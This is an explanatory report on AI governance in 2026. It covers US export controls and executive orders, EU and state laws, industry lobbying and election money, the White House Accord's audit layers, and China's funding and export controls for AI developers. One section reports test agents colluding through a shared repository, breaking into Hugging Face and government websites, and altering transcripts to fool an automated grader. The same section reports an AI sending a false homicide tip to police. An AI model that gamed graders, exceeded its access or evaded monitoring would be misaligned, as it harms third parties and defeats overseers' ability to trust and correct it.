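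These powers are slower than Lutnick's letter but much more predictable. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but its American developer can still sell it everywhere else. The act also excludes military uses, as well as research and testing before a model goes on sale. Whether it covers an accident like July's is therefore debatable, because the model that escaped was still being tested.

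California, New York and Illinois rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties from the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

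California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than OpenAI's average stock award per employee, and up to $3 million for later ones. A company with $100 billion in revenue could face an EU fine of $3 billion, 3,000 times California's maximum per violation.

Such fines alone will not deter a large developer. The disclosure may matter more, because investors, customers and courts can hold a company to its published framework, and an auditor may find information the company would prefer to omit. None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

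The federal government may override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to discourage such laws and told his advisers to seek federal legislation that would replace them, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law himself. A draft bill in Congress would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

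Federal officials prefer to point to existing law. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has cited product-liability law, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker, and has suggested outside audits (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the July hack (Cato Institute, *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*). Such lawsuits and investigations respond to harm that has already occurred, and a lawsuit can take years, by which time the model is obsolete.

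### Stopping a model and directing research

The available powers are much better at stopping a model than at deciding what a company builds:

| Power | Can it stop a model? | Can it direct development? |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, within hours and in effect worldwide | Only through bargaining |
| Defense Production Act | Not its purpose | Partly, by putting government orders first |
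| Voluntary US review | It can delay one, if the developer agrees | It can influence safeguards |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the European market | It can require safety changes |
| State laws | No approval needed before release | Hardly at all |
| Product liability | Rarely, and late | It encourages caution |

Even a stop order has limits. Lutnick's letter did not prevent Anthropic from training its next model, though the work would have slowed if its foreign employees had remained cut off from the current one. The letter would also have achieved little if Anthropic had published Fable's weights.

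The June order gave the government some influence over development through the settlement. Anthropic built the new filter, promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and offered staff and significant computing power for joint security research. The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. It is hard to tell how much the order added, because some of this continued nearly two years of work with the government and Anthropic wanted shared standards anyway.

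In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That condition is much broader than the one in the regulation, which requires a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. The White House had by then also signed a set of voluntary commitments with the leading companies, and companies will consider what happened in June when deciding how voluntary those commitments are.

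Threats remain a poor way to get new research, because a company can do the minimum and its researchers can resign.

An order to stop also has a downside, because it binds only companies within the government's reach. The intelligence firm Stratfor warned on 30 June in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that American restrictions could hand Chinese rivals a victory. China proposed export controls on some of its own AI technology in October, so customers abroad may find neither country an entirely dependable supplier. An order that lasts 18 days does little harm to the American position in the race, but one that lasted a year would let developers outside Washington's control take the lead.

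## How companies shape the rules, and what governments know about the models

Governments need a law or an agreement to give developers orders, and developers have a lot of influence over what those laws and agreements contain. The officials who write them also depend on developers for much of what they know about the models.

### Calls, appointments and closed meetings

The June order on reviewing new models is a well-documented example of companies shaping the rules. David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, all phoned President Trump in May to stop an earlier version, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), which relays reporting by Semafor and Axios. National-security officials had wanted the 90-day review in that draft, and companies wanted about 14 days. The final figure was 30 days, much closer to what the companies wanted. Sacks,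 who had left his post in March, reportedly also secured the clause that rules out licensing.

Not everyone in the industry shared the callers' view. OpenAI's chief lobbyist had broadly supported the earlier version, though Sam Altman said the final one "gets the balance right", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

People also move between the companies and the government. Sacks is a venture capitalist who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, was managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI testing institute, went to work for Anthropic. People who understand the technology mostly work for the companies that sell it, and government pay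 makes them hard to keep. But their backgrounds are a poor guide to what they will do in office. Emil Michael, a former senior executive at Uber, led the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

Some of the rule drafting happens in private. In early August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about the new testing framework, which it kept secret. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers objected. Companies at the meeting could learn what officials expected, while their competitors had to guess.

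OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a standards body since July, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, and its work would include defining how companies report incidents, according to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Altman told OpenAI staff that the companies would have to create it without the government.

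### Witnesses and lobbyists

Congressional hearings are the most public of these channels. Stanford HAI has sorted the witnesses at hearings on AI by where they work:

| Congress | Industry | Academia | Government | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | 13% | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| 116th (2019–20) | 19% | 35% | 17% | 30% |
| 117th (2021–22) | 28% | 19% | 25% | 28% |
| 118th (2023–24) | 27% | 25% | 15% | 33% |
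| 119th (2025 only) | 37% | 15% | 10% | 38% |

Among AI witnesses before Congress in 2025, the "other" group, which includes nonprofits and civil society, was one percentage point larger than industry, although Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group. The 13% for 2017–18 is based on only a handful of people, since five AI witnesses appeared in 2017. In 2025 there were 102, about 38 from industry and about ten from government. Congress now hears from nearly four company witnesses for every official, so it has fewer chances to check what companies tell it against a government expert's view.

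Lobbying is harder to follow. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, all company records. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, gives a higher combined total of $7.5 million, and Infobae attributes the gap to differences in the companies' accounting methods. By the watchdog's count, spending rose 61% in a year.

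These are small sums for the companies. OpenAI spends about as much on lobbying in three months as it gives a single employee in its average stock award. Anthropic has only now reached the level of Microsoft, which has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Still, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, Fortune (2026) reported.

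OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity tests for its models, safety oversight and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Anthropic lobbied on subjects that included export controls and who should pay for the electricity data centres use. Lobbying disclosures list subjects but not positions, so they do not show whether a company wanted stricter or weaker rules. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Financial Times that the companies are trying to win government support for the industry as much as to deter regulation, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

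### Election money on both sides

AI industry donors funded opposing campaigns in the November 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political funding network, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

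Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future won 41 of the 48 races it backed candidates in, with two still undecided at the time of the count, and Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better largely because it backed many candidates in safe seats.

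The donors often didn't get what they wanted. In a Democratic primary in Manhattan, an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent $8.3 million against him, and he lost 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on ads for Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. After the Bores race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly to Brockman's donations that he cancelled a second $25 million payment.

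Blocking a law is easier than passing one. A federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, while opponents need to stop it at only one of those points. Public First therefore got less influence per dollar than Leading the Future, even though it spent more. Public opinion may offset some of this disadvantage, since two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

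### What governments can find out

A developer starts to learn what a model can do during training. It also holds the records of what its AI agents have done. Governments mostly see what companies agree to show them.

To narrow this gap, the United States has an institute in its Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute in its technology ministry. Developers give the institutes access to models, sometimes before release and sometimes with safeguards removed. Staff test whether a model can hack a network or help with biological weapons, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to share early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs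 with White House*.

Companies have a reason to cooperate because outside testers find problems they have missed. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

The British institute had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. CAISI has far less. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions a figure of $10 million, which would pay about 50 people at the top of the main federal pay scale and leave nothing for computing. Alternatively, it would cover a year's use of AI agents, at list prices, for about 17 typical OpenAI researchers.

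Even so, the institutes can tell governments things that companies have little reason to publish. For example, they found that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 was much less successful than the strongest closed models at attacking a simulated company network. Because anyone can download Kimi K3, the result gave officials a rough idea of what an attacker could already do without anyone's permission, and of how much better the defenders' tools might be. Kimi K3 made only ten attempts, too few to measure the gap precisely. The testers also needed American developers' cooperation to run the closed models without safeguards, so a government that lost that access could no longer make such comparisons.

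Testing before release would have missed several of this year's incidents, which involved agents that companies were running themselves. In July OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills when its agents began communicating through a shared software repository. They broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to look for answers, then altered transcripts to fool the automated grader, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Months earlier, OpenAI employees had warned managers that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests, Görgen writes, citing The New York Times.

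OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI did not notice the intrusions; Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. In June, another OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that the company learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

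In October, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The White House responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). This demand will work best for incidents that companies notice, and they had not noticed the ones Transluce found.

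### The White House Accord

The White House responded to the incidents mainly with a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

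Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including whether it hacks systems it should not touch
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no sanctions, and no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The accord also does not set a single testing method or name a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company therefore chooses and pays its own auditor. Publicly traded companies also pay their own financial auditors, but federal law sets the standards for those audits, and a regulator can punish auditors who ignore them.

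In October Trump created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Nothing the White House released gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and they agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

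| What each company will do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in basic company-wide standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

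Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor but may never learn what the auditor found. Audits have no deadline for completion, so a signed contract is enough to meet the December deadline. Federal law offers one indirect means of enforcement, since the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that announced an audit and never held one would therefore be taking a legal risk. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the task force.

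### Companies ask for binding limits

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Two months later, several developers asked for more than the accord they had signed provided.

On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main elements: mandatory risk assessments, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, employee-level access for outside evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Amodei also suggested making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.

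The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control, according to an Axios column republished by Ya Libnan. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

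Sacks rejects the proposals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. When Amodei first called for a slower pace in September, Sacks answered that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, as Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) recounts. He would rely more on product liability, under which a developer already risks enormous claims if its model enables a damaging cyberattack.

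His economic argument is that audits and assessments cost about the same for any company. An audit costing $10 million a year would take 10% of the revenue of a company earning $100 million, but 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $100 billion. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does. There is also a precedent in the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carriers in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

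The usual reply is to exempt small companies. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. New York's law already applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Such exemptions answer most of the cost argument, because a company that can pay for a frontier training run can also pay for an audit. They work less well for Sacks's other example, the many small custom models that businesses use. Some of these are adapted from large open-weight models, and lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible for the adapted version.

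### Telling sincere requests from self-serving ones

Motives are hard to prove, and they may not settle the matter. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their fears. But sincere people can still write rules that suit their own company, and Sacks, a venture capitalist, has an interest in light rules for start-ups. It is more useful to look at whom each rule would burden:

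| Proposal | Who would bear most of the burden |
|---|---|
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | The leaders, whose models speed up research the most |
| A limit on ability relative to humans | The leaders, who would reach it first |
| Audits and embedded evaluators | Smaller companies, unless the law exempts them |
| Antitrust protection for talks on pace | Companies outside the talks, and customers |
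| A government power to block models | Whoever the government distrusts |

By this measure, the waiting period and the limit on ability would protect an incumbent poorly, because they give competitors time to catch up. The antitrust protection most resembles what Sacks describes. It would be odd for Anthropic to want the blocking power for commercial reasons alone, after the government made it withdraw two models in June.

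A company's record also helps in judging its motives for supporting rules. Amodei asked the Senate for a testing and auditing regime in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller and had less of a lead to protect. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly back California's transparency law before it passed. It also says it delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though outsiders cannot easily check how much the delay set it back. OpenAI's record is less consistent, because its president gave $25 million this year to a network that campaigns against strict rules.

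Critics have a better case on the choice of evaluators. Amodei named METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, as the kind of group that should get desks and access badges at AI companies. The American Conservative reports that some of METR's money comes from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year, or about 20 times CAISI's reported annual budget.

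Lawmakers could remove much of this suspicion by having a public body choose the evaluators and charge the companies for them, while leaving product liability in place. A developer that wanted rules mainly to keep out competitors would have little reason to accept evaluators it could not pick. Under this system, Anthropic would have to accept evaluators chosen by the administration that blacklisted it.

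## How China's government and AI companies divide the work

Private companies build most of China's leading AI models, although many people picture a state-run effort in which companies carry out orders. Until this autumn, the state had put very little money into DeepSeek, the best known of these companies. In the United States, developers can lobby, sue or turn down a request, so officials often have to bargain with them. But the government is more involved than it appears. Chen (2026) points out in *The Big AI State* that the Trump administration is running massive government technology projects while deregulating the industry.

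### Who owns the leading developers

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in the mid-2010s. High-Flyer used machine learning to trade shares, and by 2021 it had a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The United States restricted sales of those chips to China in 2022. In 2023 Liang turned the fund's AI research into a separate company. High-Flyer funded it for its first three years, and it had no outside investors during that time.

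DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). Its founder, Liang, put in about 20 billion yuan himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Some people had expected a state chip fund to lead the round instead. Liang owned about 90% of the company before the round, according to RB.RU's *Разработчик DeepSeek увеличил свою оценку до $50 млрд*, so he would still own about 84% if he sold no shares.

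The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the state-owned National AI Industry Investment Fund bought shares in DeepSeek directly and can vote them. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their stakes for five years. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan for roughly 0.25% of the company, so it can't outvote Liang, though it may learn things that the other investors don't.

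State investors' share of DeepSeek's funding rose from 2% in the June round to 27% in the second, according to Ifeng's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) by late October. Most of the state money in the second round came from state-owned businesses, including China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life, which invested 2–8 billion yuan each. They may well have had commercial reasons, as Tencent and the battery maker CATL presumably did. Over both rounds, technology companies provided about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%.

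Other leading developers have different backers:

| Developer | Origin | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Its founder, Tencent, CATL, state-owned companies |
| Moonshot AI | Start-up by a former Tsinghua professor | Alibaba, Tencent, venture capital |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | Hong Kong stock market, earlier private and local-government investors |
| MiniMax | Start-up | Hong Kong stock market, earlier private investors |
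| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Internet companies | Their own revenue |

Moonshot sought $1–2 billion this summer and raised $3.5 billion, at a valuation of $35 billion. (The headline of *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.) By October investors valued it at about $50 billion, and it was planning to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Z.ai has received more state funding than most. In March 2025 alone it raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

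### What the state pays for

China's best-known subsidy for AI is the state guidance fund. A government agency sets up the fund as an investment partnership, runs it and keeps a veto over its investments. The money comes from taxes and land sales, with contributions from state-owned companies and banks. The fund buys shares in companies or, more often, puts money into other funds that do.

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced Chinese government venture capital through up to four layers of funds. They found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital between 2000 and mid-2023. About $184 billion reached 9,623 AI firms, an average of $19 million each.

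Those totals are weak evidence about frontier models. The researchers counted a company as an AI firm if its business registration mentioned terms such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", so the totals include a great many companies that have never trained a large model. The data also end in the year DeepSeek and Moonshot started.

China's private investment figure for 2025, $12.4 billion, probably understates what China spends, as Lynch notes. If nearly all of the $184 billion arrived in the last ten years of the data, it averaged about $18 billion a year. Adding that to the private figure gives roughly $30 billion, about a tenth of private investment in American AI companies in 2025. This sum mixes different years and uses a very loose definition of AI, so the real gap could be wider or narrower.

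Guidance funds spread money more evenly across the country than private investors do, and they choose less proven firms. Before the investment, AI companies with private backing had produced about three times as much software as those with government backing. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500%, which is easier from a smaller base, but their total output stayed lower. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford summary of the research, concludes that it is still unclear whether the innovation justified the cost. Beraja and colleagues also warn that officials' wide discretion over the money could lead to corruption.

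The government came closer to assigning research when it named a "national team" of 15 companies between 2017 and 2019 and gave each a field to lead. Baidu got self-driving cars, Tencent medical imaging and iFlytek speech recognition. These fields are applications of AI. Alibaba and Tencent were both on the list, but neither was assigned general-purpose models. DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded after the list was complete.

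The state also pays for computing centres. According to the Cairo Review, the agency that oversees China's largest state-owned companies has pushed them to build more computing capacity. The current five-year plan adds government purchases of computing services, leasing and a national system for allocating capacity. For now, cheap computing is a subsidy. If developers came to depend on it, officials could direct research by giving chips to one project and refusing them to another.

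### Permission, the Party and travel

Since August 2023, developers have had to assess the security of any generative AI service they offer to the public in China and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, they test the model on at least 2,000 questions. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Developers must also sample their training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful.

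By April 2024 China's government had approved 117 models. Officials can block a model's public release by refusing to register it, a power Congress has never given any American agency. Registration affects research much less, because companies don't need to register models they use only internally.

The Communist Party also has organisations inside companies. Its constitution calls for one wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support their activities. These organisations pass political guidance to managers and keep the Party informed about the business, but they do not normally vote on a private company's decisions. State investors have sometimes gone further by buying "golden shares", tiny stakes with special rights. In 2021 one took a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. There is little public evidence that either arrangement determines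 how a company trains its models.

Travel limits affect researchers more directly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. The Information then reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. Such limits keep knowledge in the country, but they also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues and might discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

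These measures affect research in quite different ways:

| Measure | Effect on research |
|---|---|
| Guidance funds | Subsidise companies, rarely choosing projects |
| "National team" | Directs some applied work |
| State computing centres | Subsidise it, and could direct it later |
| Registration | Constrains training data and public release |
| Party organisations | Pass on political priorities |
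| Travel limits | Constrain researchers |
| Pressure to use Chinese chips | Directs engineering work |

### Chips as the main reason for state pressure

US export controls have raised the price of computing in China. While DeepSeek was raising its second funding round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries, according to Ifeng. The company doubled its fundraising target partly for this reason and partly for fear that an AI bubble might burst.

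At the higher price, the whole 105.5 billion yuan would buy about 44,000 B300s, about 12,000 fewer than it would have bought four months earlier. If a B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, those chips would equal about 110,000 H100s, less than a tenth of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

The shortage has limited the size of Chinese training runs. The largest took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Training Grok 4 took about 25 times as many. Chinese developers make up some of the difference with a design called mixture of experts, in which a very large model uses only a small part of its network for each task. Some may also be getting around the controls. A White House official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on restricted Nvidia chips.

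Beijing has responded by paying for Chinese chips and pressing companies to use them. In 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, more than twice what DeepSeek has raised in its two rounds combined. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. That month the Financial Times also reported that some local governments were halving electricity bills for large data centres that used domestic chips.

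This pressure can slow companies down. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. Training kept failing even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips and delayed the release. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, though running a model is easier than training one. Meituan has since trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so the policy is beginning to work.

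Two Chinese chipmakers, the state-owned SMIC and the memory producer CXMT, invested in DeepSeek's second funding round. Both have a commercial interest in a customer that can make their products work.

### The draft export controls of 16 October

China now also wants to control what its AI companies send abroad. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. Of the 23 that concern AI, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal.

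Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the details. The bans cover tools that write malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, high-performance agents for defence and core government systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive legal category. Technologies that would need a licence include some chip designs, software for linking more than 10,000 AI chips, and tools for finding software vulnerabilities. So would the weights, source code and architecture of any model that passes one of these tests:

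- at least 10²⁶ operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten on certain measures of capability

No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by late October, and only four, including Kimi K3, were over the second, by ChinaTalk's count. A developer could deliberately stay below 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test is harder to avoid, because the draft mentions usage, safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance, and does not name an official ranking.

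How a company supplies a model would matter as much as the model itself:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app or API | Outside the controls |
| Keeps distributing weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes a new large model's weights | May qualify for automatic licensing |
| Runs a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | An export, but may qualify for automatic licensing |
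| Gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer | Needs a licence |

The open-source exemption covers only technology already in the public domain, so it does not apply to a new model's weights until the company publishes them. For new releases, the ministry promises automatic licensing, which lets an export go ahead once the company has registered it, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. A developer would probably still be free to publish, but the government would know beforehand and could change the procedure later.

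The rules would also make it harder for founders to sell their companies to foreign buyers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects the draft to require an export licence for any similar sale, even if the company had moved abroad.

Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the proposed list, even if the export had already begun. Registration is also required when a foreign owner takes control of the technology. The consultation closed on 15 November, but on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal.

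The commerce ministry says the controls will prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, sees them as a signal to the West, since the list also covers solar power and biotechnology, where Chinese companies are increasingly strong. Both explanations are plausible, because a ban on exporting attack tools fits the safety argument well, while a licence requirement for chip designs does much more to protect Chinese technology. Leonhard Xu, another consultant, points out in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) that an export control usually isn't an export ban.

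Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The draft may not be the only cause, since American developers also restrict hacking abilities and a company that keeps its weights can charge for access. The head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office had already said in May that Chinese developers were closing some of their models.

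### Whether Beijing has more control than Washington

Beijing has wider legal powers than Washington and faces less resistance when it uses them. It can refuse to register a model, block the sale of a company and call in executives at short notice. A court in San Francisco granted Anthropic an injunction against the Defense Department, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese court granting one against the security authorities.

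An investigation this autumn showed the reach and limits of that power. On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of misusing Claude. It said that Moonshot had passed more than 23 million exchanges to Claude between May and July and DeepSeek 12.1 million in two weeks, and that some came from the companies' own users. According to Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*, one case involved engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

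The Cyberspace Administration reportedly summoned all seven companies, then sent officials to question staff at DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices (The Standard, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*). Few American agencies could act so quickly. But if Anthropic is right, two of China's most important developers were sending police data to an American company for weeks, and the regulator seems to have learned of it from that company's report.

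Ownership is also weaker evidence of state control than people assume. Liang owns most of DeepSeek's shares and controls the votes of nearly all the first-round investors. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in their country's military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. China keeps its military work secret, so the lack of public evidence proves little, but Anthropic's placement of engineers at the agency is well documented.

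The US government also intervened more drastically in 2026, issuing an order against Anthropic in June and having a say in who could use GPT-5.6 first. No comparable order to a leading Chinese developer is publicly known. The Chinese government may not need one, because it can object to a model before it is released to the public in China.

On balance, Beijing has more control, mainly over what models may say, where data and people go, and who may buy a company. It has less control over research than "state-run" implies. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would work only on making its models more intelligent, and the state investors still joined the next funding round.

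### Whether control speeds developers up

State support has probably helped most with money and chips. State-owned companies gave DeepSeek about 28 billion yuan in October, when investors elsewhere were growing nervous about AI spending. Rules that reserve part of the market for Chinese chips bring customers to Huawei and SMIC while their products are still worse than Nvidia's. The rules slow developers now in return for a chip supply that Washington can't cut off.

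The harm from political control is harder to measure. When news of the investigation broke, Z.ai's shares fell by as much as 7.4% and MiniMax's by 6.3%, though neither was its main target. A fund manager quoted in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* thought uncertainty about regulation might slow model development. But the falls in share prices reflect investors' fears, not necessarily actual harm, and DeepSeek completed its record fundraising a few weeks later.

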